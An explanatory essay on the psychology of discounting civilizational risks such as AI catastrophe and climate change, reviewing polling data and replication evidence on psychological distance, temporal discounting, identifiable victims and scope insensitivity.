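# Why informed people discount abstract civilizational risks, and what that means for AI

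## What discounting a civilizational risk means and how it is tested

A civilizational risk is an event that could kill a large share of humanity, cause its extinction, or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change. Catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause harm on that scale through misuse or loss of human control, is now listed with them. For half a century, psychologists have studied how people judge danger, and several writers have concluded from that work that people give such risks too little weight.

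The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll that shows the discounting these writers want to explain. Of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% called it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% called extinction likely without naming AI, about 2% did both. That is close to the 1.6% (6% of 27%) one would expect if the two answers were unrelated.

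"Don't care" is the magazine's interpretation. Voters could name only two issues, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities that October. Someone can care a good deal about AI and still name two of those instead.

### Four responses and two faults

It helps to distinguish four responses to a risk. Belief is how likely a person thinks the event is, worry is how she feels about it, attention is how often she thinks about it, and priority is how she ranks it against other concerns.

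A nurse might tell a pollster that the chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime is one in five. The thought upsets her somewhat, but she hasn't considered it since the spring, and in November she chooses a candidate based on the cost of health insurance. Her belief in the risk is high, her worry is moderate, and her attention and priority are low. A reporter who covers AI companies might think about the same catastrophe every working day but put its chance at one in ten thousand.

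Surveys on climate change show the same spread across a whole population. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports an April survey of 1,068 American adults. It found that 68% thought global warming was happening and 66% were at least somewhat worried, though only 29% were very worried. Attention was much lower, with 31% discussing the subject with family and friends at least occasionally and 17% hearing people they know mention it at least once a month. The companion report on politics and policy found that 49% of registered voters wanted global warming to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. Americans can therefore be made to look complacent or alarmed, depending on whether a writer quotes the 17% or the 66%.

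The results also depend on the form of the question. Respondents can rate any number of issues a "high priority" but can name only two top issues, so the 49% for climate and the 6% for AI do not measure the same thing. Far more people can also worry about a risk than consider it likely. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, far above the 27% of voters who called extinction likely. The two findings are compatible, since a one-in-twenty chance of a fatal illness is unlikely but still worth worrying about.

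Discounting a risk means giving it less weight than the evidence, or one's own stated beliefs, would warrant. (Economists use the word differently, to mean counting a cost or benefit less because it comes later.) The definition covers two faults. One is believing in a risk less than the evidence supports, as when a homeowner thinks a flood is impossible on a plain that has flooded every thirty years. The other is acting on a risk less than one's own beliefs support, as when her neighbor expects a flood but doesn't buy cheap insurance. Both houses are uninsured, so the two owners look the same to an insurer. Flood records might change the homeowner's mind, but they wouldn't help with her neighbor, because he already expects a flood.

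A researcher needs a standard to judge whether someone discounts a risk in belief or in action. For belief, the standard is an independent estimate of the risk. Historical records provide one for floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about the risk. For action, the researcher needs to know what the person could usefully do. In the April survey, only 37% of registered voters were at least moderately confident that people like them, working together, could affect what the federal government does about global warming. A voter who believes in the danger but doubts that her efforts would matter may be underestimating her influence, but she is not discounting the risk.

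### Where the claim comes from

The research began with more ordinary hazards. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate technologies and activities on a range of characteristics, then used factor analysis to find which ratings rose and fell together. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) placed 81 hazards on two dimensions. "Dread" combines lack of control with catastrophic consequences, and nerve gas, reactor accidents and nuclear weapons fallout score high on it. "Unknown" combines newness with effects that are hard to detect or foresee, as with radiation and DNA technology.

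People don't necessarily overlook catastrophes, since catastrophic potential raises dread. An AI system beyond human control would also be new, so it should score high on both dimensions. The claim that people neglect such risks therefore needed another argument, and the psychologist Elke Weber made one for climate change.

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) tried to explain why global warming "does not scare us (yet)". Feelings, above all worry, move people to protect themselves. Personal experience produces those feelings more effectively than statistics do, and a delayed, abstract, statistical danger produces little feeling. Weber thought many people pictured climate change as a gradual change they could escape, for example by moving from Miami to Vancouver. She also warned that raising worry about one danger might lower worry about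 others, as if people had a finite pool of it.

Weber's most direct evidence on the effect of experience came from two experiments with cards and real money. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine in ten cards paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so both decks were worth $9 a card on average. When people learned the payoffs by turning over cards for as long as they liked, 24% chose the safe deck, compared with 72% when the experimenters showed them the odds in a pie chart. Her explanation is that people who learn from experience give the most weight to recent events, and a rare event has usually not happened recently.

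This result fits poorly with the wider claim. People can learn about extinctions only from descriptions, and in the card experiment the people given a description gave the rare bad outcome more weight. Weber acknowledges this general pattern but notes that people sometimes ignore a small risk altogether, as when they decline subsidized flood insurance. She leaves open what determines whether people give a small risk more weight or ignore it.

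The "yet" in her title reflected her expectation that growing personal evidence of warming would eventually make people worry, perhaps too late. By April 2026, 46% of American adults said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming. Worry was widespread, as she predicted, but the share who heard acquaintances mention global warming at least monthly had fallen to 17%, from a peak of 25% in 2021–22.

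In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008; draft dated August 2006), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher then at the Singularity Institute in California, made a broader case without citing Weber. He went through the main findings on errors of judgment and applied each to human extinction. People have no memory of a human extinction, so they may underestimate its likelihood. They take good news about a technology's benefits as a sign that its risks are low. They are overconfident, and they look harder for reasons humanity will survive than for reasons it might not. Each person also watches for signs of alarm in others, who are doing the same.

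Several of these biases can also make people overestimate a risk. People overestimate dramatic causes of death, and in one study Yudkowsky describes, they ranked homicide above diabetes. They also tend to find a story more probable when it has more detail, although each added detail can only make it less probable. A vivid account of an AI takeover could therefore make the danger seem likelier than it is. Yudkowsky recognized this and told readers to examine their own side's arguments as hard as their opponents'. He added that anyone who accuses others of bias should first show that those people have the facts wrong. That is good advice here, because we cannot determine whether AI could end humanity by studying the psychology of doubters.

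He admitted that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed, and thought that there should be one. He was also writing before psychologists began, in the 2010s, to repeat published experiments on a large scale. Much of the relevant evidence is newer than his chapter, and it bears on these proposed mechanisms:

- Psychological distance: people feel less about a danger that seems far from them in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. Construal-level theory adds that they think about distant things more abstractly.
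- Scope insensitivity: people value a large harm little more than a much smaller one of the same kind.
- Psychic numbing: feeling for victims weakens as their number grows.
- Identifiable victim effect: people help one specific victim more than anonymous or statistical victims.
- Finite pool of worry: worrying more about one threat reduces worry about others.
- Finite pool of attention: attending more to one threat reduces attention to others, whatever happens to worry.
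- Exponential growth bias: people underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it multiplies at a constant rate, and so may react late.
- Missing experience: people judge a danger by the cases they have lived through or can recall.
- Bystander effect: people who see others staying calm conclude that nothing is wrong, or leave the problem to them.

These are separate claims about different responses, so good evidence for one does not support the others. For instance, growth bias would lower belief, while a finite pool of attention could leave both belief and worry unchanged.

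### How to read the studies

Many of the experiments share a design. Researchers divide people at random into two groups, treat the groups differently and compare the averages. The effect size *d* gives the difference in standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

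Suppose people who see a photograph of one victim give $6 on average, people who see a statistic give $5, and the standard deviation is $5. Then *d* is 0.2. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If gifts follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that about 58% of the photograph group give more than the statistic group's average. If the photograph had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

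A confidence interval shows how far a result could be off because of chance in drawing the sample. For a percentage *p* from a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side. With 1,068 people that is at most 3 points, so the interval for the 66% who worry about global warming runs from about 63% to 69%. If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true figure. The interval doesn't account for error from a badly worded question. In an experiment, a narrow interval around zero is evidence that the effect is absent or tiny, but a wide one that includes zero shows only that the study was too small to tell.

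Small studies mislead more when there is publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Suppose the true effect is *d* = 0.1 and many laboratories test it with 50 people per group. A result will be statistically significant only if the observed *d* is about 0.4 or more. If journals publish only the significant results, the published effects will be at least about four times the true size. A meta-analysis, which pools the published studies, will overestimate the effect too unless the analysts correct for the bias. Registered reports remove much of the problem because the journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect any data, and commits to publishing whatever they find.

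Researchers can replicate a study directly, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they can with new people, or conceptually, by testing the same idea with another method. A successful conceptual replication shows how widely the idea applies, but a failed one is easy to explain away because a defender can blame the new method. A theory can collect dozens of conceptual successes while the failures go unpublished. Large direct replications therefore deserve the most weight in judging whether an effect exists.

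It also matters whether participants acted or only answered questions. In a well-known study of scope insensitivity that Yudkowsky recounts, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The choice was hypothetical, so nobody paid anything. Survey answers about worry or priority report a state of mind and also require no payment or action. Evidence of behavior is harder to find and usually shows people doing less than they say they would. In the April survey, 31% of registered voters said they would contact government officials about global warming if asked, and 10% said they had done so in the past year. Only 2% were in a campaign to press elected officials for action, though 29% said they would definitely or probably join one.

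### Why every application to AI is an extrapolation

Experimenters can sometimes stage a danger that participants think might be real and record what they do about it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep under a door into a room where people sat. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

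Researchers can't directly test how people respond to the end of civilization. A convincing hoax would be unethical, and a real catastrophe would have no control group and could not be repeated. They instead study how people respond to floods and pandemics, to disasters described to participants, and to choices involving a few dollars. Each substitute requires an assumption, such as that people treat human extinction the way they treat a one-in-ten chance of not getting $10.

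Yudkowsky himself doubted assumptions of this kind. He had the impression, which he called anecdotal, that people start to think differently at some point beyond the largest disasters in history, such as at 500 million deaths or at extinction. It seemed to him that they then treat the events more like myth or film, and calmly discuss what would horrify them on the scale of one city. If he was right, even a sound finding about small harms might not apply to extinction.

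So far, people have encountered the civilizational risk from AI only through warnings, so researchers can measure a real response by showing them one. But these experiments usually last minutes, and the complaint about complacency is about what whole societies do over years.

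## Tests of psychological distance in the laboratory and in climate research

People often explain public calm about climate change by saying that it seems like somebody else's problem, far away and decades off. The explanation combines three claims: that the danger seems distant, that distance makes people think about it abstractly, and that abstract thinking leaves them with little urge to act. A campaigner who accepts all three will try to make the danger seem near, for example by showing people photographs of a flood in their own county instead of a graph of global temperature.

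The explanation holds only if all three claims are true, and researchers have tested each of them. Most of the tests concern climate change or everyday activities such as locking a door.

### Whether the danger seems distant

In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), the environmental psychologists Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed 27 opinion polls and found that most people think climate change is already happening and affects the places where they live. The claim that people see the danger as distant is therefore mostly wrong.

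That still leaves a sizable minority, and fewer than half of the Americans in the Yale survey said they had felt the effects themselves. The idea may also have been truer in 2006, when Weber was writing.

Polls measure where and when people believe harm occurs, which isn't quite the same as how near it feels. A man in Phoenix can know that summers are getting hotter and never think of climate change when he chooses a car. We also can't infer much about AI from these polls, because an AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the hotter summers and could seem remote to people who regard climate change as a local problem.

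### From distance to abstraction

Construal-level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed in the 1990s, holds that distance makes thought abstract. To construe something is to form a mental picture of it. The theory covers distance in time, space, social closeness and likelihood. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates distance in time with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating the couple's love. The day before, she wonders what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

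Psychologists usually measure abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that gives two descriptions for each of 25 everyday activities, one of how a person does it and one of why. For "locking a door", the concrete option is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract option is "securing the house". Participants pick the description they prefer, and their score is the number of abstract options they choose.

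In a 1998 study, Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these items to 32 people. Some imagined doing the activities tomorrow, and the others imagined doing them next year. The next-year group chose more abstract descriptions (effect size *d* = 0.92).

One way to picture an effect of that size is to draw one person at random from each group and ask how often the "distant" person has the more abstract score. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, then

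chance = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With no effect the chance is 50%, and with a *d* of 0.92 it is 74%. But 32 people can't pin an effect down. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66, which corresponds to anything from 55% to 88%.

Hundreds of experiments followed. In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) combined 267 of them from 106 papers. They found that distance had medium-sized effects on abstraction and on the judgments and behavior that are supposed to follow from it. The average effect on abstraction was 0.475. It was about the same for all four kinds of distance and for older and newer studies, and independent laboratories found effects as large as those from Liberman's and Trope's groups. The researchers took this consistency as a sign that the effect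 was real and their estimate reasonably accurate.

The consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the earlier experiments that Calderon and colleagues examined had 70 participants or fewer. With 35 people in each group, an effect must reach a *d* of about 0.48 to be statistically significant, which is almost exactly the average in the meta-analysis. Publication bias would push published effects above that threshold regardless of who ran the studies or when.

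If the true effect were 0.475, a study with 70 people would detect it only about half the time, so roughly half of such studies should have failed to find it. According to Calderon and colleagues, Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the meta-analysis in 2024 and found far more positive results than studies of that size should produce.

Researchers have tried to correct the average for the missing failures, but different methods give different answers. Soderberg and her colleagues used trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies until the results lie evenly around the mean. It added 39 and lowered the average to 0.30. They noted that real differences between studies could also make the results lopsided, in which case the correction would go too far. Maier and colleagues averaged over several models of publication bias and got an estimate near zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not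 Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this technique pulls estimates toward zero even when an effect exists, partly because it gives weight in advance to the possibility of no effect.

New data are a better guide than either correction. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes how Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses with large, preregistered, multi-laboratory replications on 15 topics in psychology. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect for 12 of the 15 topics. On average, its estimate was nearly three times as large as the replication's. Three standard corrections for publication bias, including trim and fill, did not bring the estimates meaningfully closer.

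### The replication in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues published a large replication of construal-level theory in April 2026, as a registered report. They recruited 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, which collected usable data from 11,775 people. There were four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and each participant took part in one. All four used the Behavior Identification Form.

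The laboratories tested distance in time by repeating the 1998 study with materials from its authors. They tested distance in space by repeating a 2006 study by Fujita and colleagues, in which 68 New York students imagined moving to an apartment just outside either New York or Los Angeles. The team screened the literature for similar studies of likelihood and social closeness, found none suitable, and adapted the same design instead.

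| Kind of distance | What the near and distant groups imagined | Original *d* | New *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Moving to a home just outside their city, or to one near a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving, or a 5% chance | no original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
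| Social closeness | A person much like themselves doing the activities, or a person unlike them | no original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |

Only time had an effect in the direction the theory predicts, and it was less than a tenth of the original size. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. A random "next year" participant had a 52% chance of scoring more abstractly than a random "tomorrow" participant, down from 74% in the original study. The estimates for space and likelihood were close to zero, with intervals narrow enough to rule out even an effect of 0.2.

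Two earlier attempts to replicate experiments on likelihood had failed. They had 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals.

Social closeness had almost no effect on how abstractly participants described a person's actions once the researchers accounted for a flaw in the questionnaire (*d* = 0.006). Each participant imagined someone similar or dissimilar to themselves. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might imagine either Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or Paul, who is 44 and doesn't. Before the adjustment, participants described the similar person's actions *more* abstractly, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But the questionnaire's abstract descriptions also tend to be more flattering, as "showing friendliness" sounds nicer than "saying hello". A reviewer noticed this before the data came in, and a separate group of raters confirmed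 it. Participants apparently chose kinder descriptions for someone like themselves, and these happened to be the abstract ones.

The same adjustment raised the average effect for time slightly, to 0.12. Five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, but another five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

An experiment would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. None of the earlier experiments the team examined came close to that power. If the new estimate is about right, the published studies could have detected the effect only by luck, and the published successes are a poor guide to how many times researchers looked for it.

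The participants had a median age of 20, and 69% were women. Most of the laboratories gave them course credit, so most were presumably students. None of the laboratories was in Africa or South America. The original studies also relied heavily on students, so the use of students doesn't explain why the effects shrank, but it is a reason for caution in applying the results to older people, who make up most of any electorate.

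### What the theory's defenders reply

Defenders of the theory answered in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal. They point to other evidence, including recent preregistered studies with larger samples, and argue that the replication fell short of normal standards. They say that many participants were inattentive, that some were not tested in their native language, and that some translations lost the intended meaning. They also say that the distance instructions were confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant the options sounded, and that the checks did not test the instructions participants received. Their reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new study both show an effect of distance in time.

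Some of these complaints can be checked against the project's own results. Inattentive people answer much the same way in both groups, so they shrink the measured effect roughly in proportion to their number. To shrink a true effect of 0.92 to 0.08, about 91% of the participants would have had to be inattentive. In fact 17% failed a question about what they had been told to imagine, and when the team left them out, the estimate for time was still 0.08. (The interval then just included zero.)

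If bad translations had hidden a large effect, the laboratories that worked in English would have found it and the others would not. But the results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that country or language mattered.

The criticism of the distance instructions is stronger. To check them, the team asked people who had not taken part in the time experiment how near or far an event "tomorrow" or "next year" felt. The difference was large (*d* = 0.98). This shows that the words convey distance when people are asked about them directly, but not that students had next year in mind while choosing between "chewing and swallowing" and "getting nutrition".

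A stronger instruction does seem to help. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had students at the University of California, Davis, pick out the date one day or one year ahead and spend a minute imagining their life then, before filling in the questionnaire. They preregistered the study and excluded anyone who got the date wrong or later misremembered the time frame. Among the remaining 485 students, the one-year group chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25 and the one-day group 12.6, a *d* of 0.28. With an effect of that size, a random student from the one-year group has a 58% chance of having a more abstract score than a random student from the one-day group.

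This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the theory, and it comes from sympathetic researchers. Alison Ledgerwood also co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis, which she and her colleagues now think probably overestimated the effect. They also list four published studies that used the questionnaire, with 26 to 68 participants each and effects between 0.54 and 0.88. In an unpublished study with 897 participants, the effect went the other way (−0.18).

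*A case study for optimizing research paradigms* instead has each participant consider both distances. Comparing each participant's own responses removes much of the random variation, and the study did find an effect of time. But participants who see both versions can more easily guess what the researcher expects.

However, this defence also undermines the original study, because the replication used the 1998 instructions almost word for word. If "imagine doing this next year" is too weak to change how people think, it was too weak in 1998, and the original result of 0.92 came from luck or selective publication. Defenders can reasonably say that the 2026 project tested the theory badly, but then they can't count older studies that tested it in the same way as evidence for it.

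The questionnaire is harder to blame. Before the project began, the lead authors tested five measures of abstraction by telling people to think in more abstract or more concrete terms. Only scores on the Behavior Identification Form shifted as expected, and the effect was large (*d* = 1.42). However, the form covers only one aspect of abstraction, the difference between how and why. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, and suggests that psychologists revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures.

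The two sides disagree less about distance in time than their exchange suggests. Calderon's team found a small effect, and Sánchez's team a somewhat larger one. A true *d* between about 0.10 and 0.16 would fit both confidence intervals. For space and likelihood, the large replication does not support the theory, and the commentary's reanalysis and new study both concern time. The lack of support on likelihood matters for civilizational risks, because people set these risks aside at least as often because they seem unlikely as because they seem years away.

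These experiments all compare tomorrow with next year, but people expect the worst effects of climate change much later. The 2015 meta-analysis found that the effect varied with the length of the time gap, so a gap of fifty years might have a larger effect. No replication as large as the 2026 one has shown this.

### From distance to inaction

Calderon and colleagues measured how people describe actions. They did not test whether distance changes what people do, so their results leave open the possibility that it does. But the results do limit one route. Suppose distance affects action only by making thought more abstract. Its effect on action is then a product:

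effect on action = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the number of standard deviations by which distance raises abstraction, and *b* is the number of standard deviations by which action changes for each standard deviation of added abstraction. If *a* is 0.08 and *b* is a generous 0.5, distance changes action by 0.04 standard deviations, which no ordinary experiment could detect. Even if *a* is 0.28, the figure from Davis, the change is only 0.14.

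*b* may not have the right sign, either. In construal-level theory, thinking abstractly means thinking about purposes. A woman who sees writing to her senator as "protecting my grandchildren" is thinking more abstractly than one who sees it as "finding a stamp", and she is surely no less likely to write. The popular explanation uses the theory's terms but adds a claim about motivation that the theory does not require.

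Yet the 2015 meta-analysis also found medium-sized effects of distance on judgments and behavior. Calderon and her colleagues ask how such a small change in abstraction could have such large effects. Either the published effects on judgments and behavior are also inflated, or distance works in some other way.

Good evidence suggests that many of the published effects of psychological distance are inflated. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory, each with two and a half times as many people as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was smaller than a correlation of 0.10, which is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. The random selection makes it hard to object that the studies were chosen because they were weak.

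Studies of moral judgment have also produced conflicting results. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge distant wrongs more harshly than near ones, and distant good deeds more favorably. In 2012 Gong and Medin reported the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić's *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* later described four larger studies, which found no systematic effect of distance in time but did find the effect of social distance reported in 2008. Even the original finding would be an odd explanation for complacency, since it implied that people take a wrong more seriously when it is far away.

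Distance might still discourage action without involving abstraction. Weber thought that a delayed danger fails to produce worry, and a person could picture a flood in 2070 in complete detail and still not worry about it. The laboratory studies of abstraction do not test this idea. To test it, researchers have to relate distance directly to concern or behavior, and most studies that do this are about climate change.

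Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute reviewed both that work and the polls. In the polls, people who see climate change as near do not consistently do more about it than people who see it as far away. Where the two are correlated, the polls can't establish which caused the other, since someone who already cares about the climate will read more about it and learn more about its local effects. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assign people to read about either nearby or remote effects. The review found that reading about nearby effects did not consistently increase climate action in these experiments either.

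In the largest test, published a year later as *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues compared 11 short interventions proposed by experts, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One intervention tried to reduce psychological distance by having participants read about recent disasters in their own country that were linked to climate change, then write about the effects on their own community. In other interventions, participants wrote a letter to a member of a future generation or read a deliberately frightening account of what climate change will do.

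The researchers measured four outcomes. Participants rated how much they believed statements about climate change, such as that it poses a serious threat to humanity, and how much they supported various climate policies. They said whether they would share information about climate change on social media. They could also do a tedious task, picking out numbers on a screen, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page completed.

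Reducing distance raised belief the most (2.3%), the letter to the future raised policy support the most (2.6%), and the frightening account raised sharing the most (12.1%). No intervention increased the number of trees, and several reduced it, perhaps because people who had just finished a writing exercise had less patience for a boring task.

Bringing climate change closer in this way slightly raised belief, and with so many participants the effect is unlikely to be a fluke, but it didn't change effortful behavior. The test also doesn't isolate distance. A person who reads about a deadly flood in her own country learns that the danger is near, but she also gets a vivid story and possibly some new facts, and any of these could have raised her belief. The interventions worked mainly on people who were not already skeptical about climate change.

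In a 2025 megastudy (a single experiment that compares many interventions), Goldwert, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans to see which increased political, public and financial advocacy for the climate. The most consistently successful intervention told people that acting together works and feels good, and it raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. For many people, the obstacle to action may be the doubt about collective action that voters expressed in the Yale survey, and photographs of a nearby flood would not remove that doubt.

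AI campaigners have reason to expect little effect from just making the risks feel close, though researchers have begun to directly compare concrete AI warnings with abstract ones. Repeated exposure might still have more effect than one short session.

### Impatience is a different finding

A reader who knows some economics may think that all this doubt about distance goes too far, because it is well established that people care less about the future. They do, in a specific sense. Most people prefer a smaller reward soon to a somewhat larger one later, which economists call temporal discounting. In the simplest model, a sum *A* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of

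*V* = *A* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the person's yearly discount rate. Someone with a rate of 10% is indifferent between $100 today and $110 in a year.

Temporal discounting has held up very well, unlike the findings on abstraction. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues tested it on 13,629 people in 61 countries, with sums adjusted to local currencies and incomes. They found discounting in every country, along with five well-known departures from the simple model. For instance, people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and gains more steeply than losses.

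Present bias is the departure from constant discounting that matters most here. Many people take $100 today over $110 in a year, yet prefer $110 in two years to $100 in one. No single annual discount rate can produce both choices, because the first requires a rate above 10% and the second a rate below it. Such a person is willing to wait if the wait starts a year from now, but when that year has passed, she will want the $100 at once.

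The experiments measure how much less people want a reward when it is delayed. They don't show that distant dangers seem unreal. Participants know exactly what they would get and when, and they can picture $110 in a year as clearly as $100 now. A person who gives later years little weight hasn't necessarily misjudged any risk. She may fully believe a forecast for 2080 and still decide that other things come first. Whether she is wrong to do so is an ethical question, particularly when the people who would suffer in 2080 are not the people who would pay for prevention now.

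Present bias is closer to a fault in the sense used here, because it leads people to act against their own plans. A government that agrees each year to start an expensive safety program the following year gives the danger less weight than its own beliefs justify. The experiments give some reason to expect this kind of delay, although they concern individuals and money, and governments have other motives for delaying.

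Impatience could explain more of people's indifference to a harm the later they expect it. Someone who discounts the future at 10% a year gives a loss fifty years away less than 1% of the weight of the same loss today, and a loss five years away 62%. Ordinary impatience could therefore account for a good deal of indifference to sea levels in the 2070s, but for much less of the inaction of someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe within five years.

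## Experiments on large death tolls, single victims and human extinction

Many writers also blame indifference on the size of a catastrophe. Billions of deaths may be too many to grasp emotionally, so people might react no more strongly than they would to a plane crash. In *If I Look At The Mass*, Slovic asks why good people ignore genocide. His title comes from Mother Teresa's remark, "If I look at the mass I will never act."

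This argument often runs together three claims:

- The identifiable victim effect concerns who the victims are. It predicts that people give more after reading about one named child than after reading statistics about millions of hungry children.
- Psychic numbing concerns how many people are in danger. In a well-known experiment, an aid program saves 4,500 refugees in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000. Numbing predicts that people value the program less in the larger camp.
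- Scope insensitivity concerns how many victims an action would help. In the bird study that Yudkowsky recounts, by Desvousges and colleagues, people offered almost as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

Any one of these effects can occur without the others. A donor who gives $10 to save one named child and $1,000 to save a hundred named children is fully sensitive to scope, even if she would give only half as much for unnamed children.

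Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, describe numbing with a formula from research on the senses:

felt size = *k* × *N*^*β*

*N* is the number of deaths, *k* is a constant, and *β* determines how quickly the feeling grows. If *β* is 1, every death adds the same amount. In some studies of brightness *β* is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. In a study of perceived war deaths it was 0.32, so a war with ten times the deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day, *β* rose to 0.99 and the numbing almost disappeared. The answers in the bird study imply a *β* of about 0.02, which makes the curve almost flat.

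Even at 0.02, more victims still matter slightly more in total. Some psychologists make a stronger claim, which they call compassion fade. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes compassion that levels off as the number of victims grows from compassion that falls. If compassion falls, people care less about eight children than about one.

### One named child

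*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on identifiable victims. An experimenter paid people sitting alone in a student center in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills to complete a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version described food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. The other showed a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and promised that any gift would go to her. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who read the statistics gave $1.17, a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

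The researchers also tried to correct the inconsistency by having some participants first read that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Giving became more consistent because gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts after the statistics hardly changed ($1.26). In another of their experiments, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

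Small and colleagues attribute the difference to sympathy. But in the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. The letters also differed in how much a donation could achieve, since five dollars could plausibly change one girl's life but would do almost nothing about hunger in four countries. An earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by asking for donations to build a house for a family that either "has been selected" or "will be selected". Neither letter said who the family was, yet people gave more when the charity had already chosen the family.

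In 2005, Kogut and Ritov tried to separate the effect of identifying victims from the effect of there being only one. They told students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, with or without the children's names, ages and pictures, and asked how much they would contribute toward an expensive treatment. These details increased the amount only when there was one child. Each of the four groups had only about 30 students.

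Larger studies have not found either result. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated the sick-child experiment with 2,003 Americans, keeping 1,835 after exclusions. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. The average was about $3 whether they read about one child or eight, and whether or not they saw the children's names and faces. Participants did offer somewhat less for named Russian children than for named American ones (*d* = 0.24).

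Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment and found no effect either. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports an estimate of zero, with an interval that excludes a *d* above about 0.11. Maier, Wong and Feldman also reanalyzed a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which had combined 41 effects and found a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a *d* of 0.1. Correcting for publication bias reduced the correlation to 0.002. Such corrections can go too far, as critics said of the one for construal-level theory, but the uncorrected data lead to much the same conclusion. The three most powerful studies in the meta-analysis all found effects close to zero, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

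The best defense of the original finding is that the replications used hypothetical money. To donate, Small's participants had to hand over dollar bills they were holding, whereas giving away an imaginary $5 costs nothing. In the replication by Majumder and colleagues, about 36% of those who read about named American children offered the full $5, which left little room for any condition to raise the average. Kogut and Ritov had set no maximum. Majumder and colleagues also blurred the photographs slightly.

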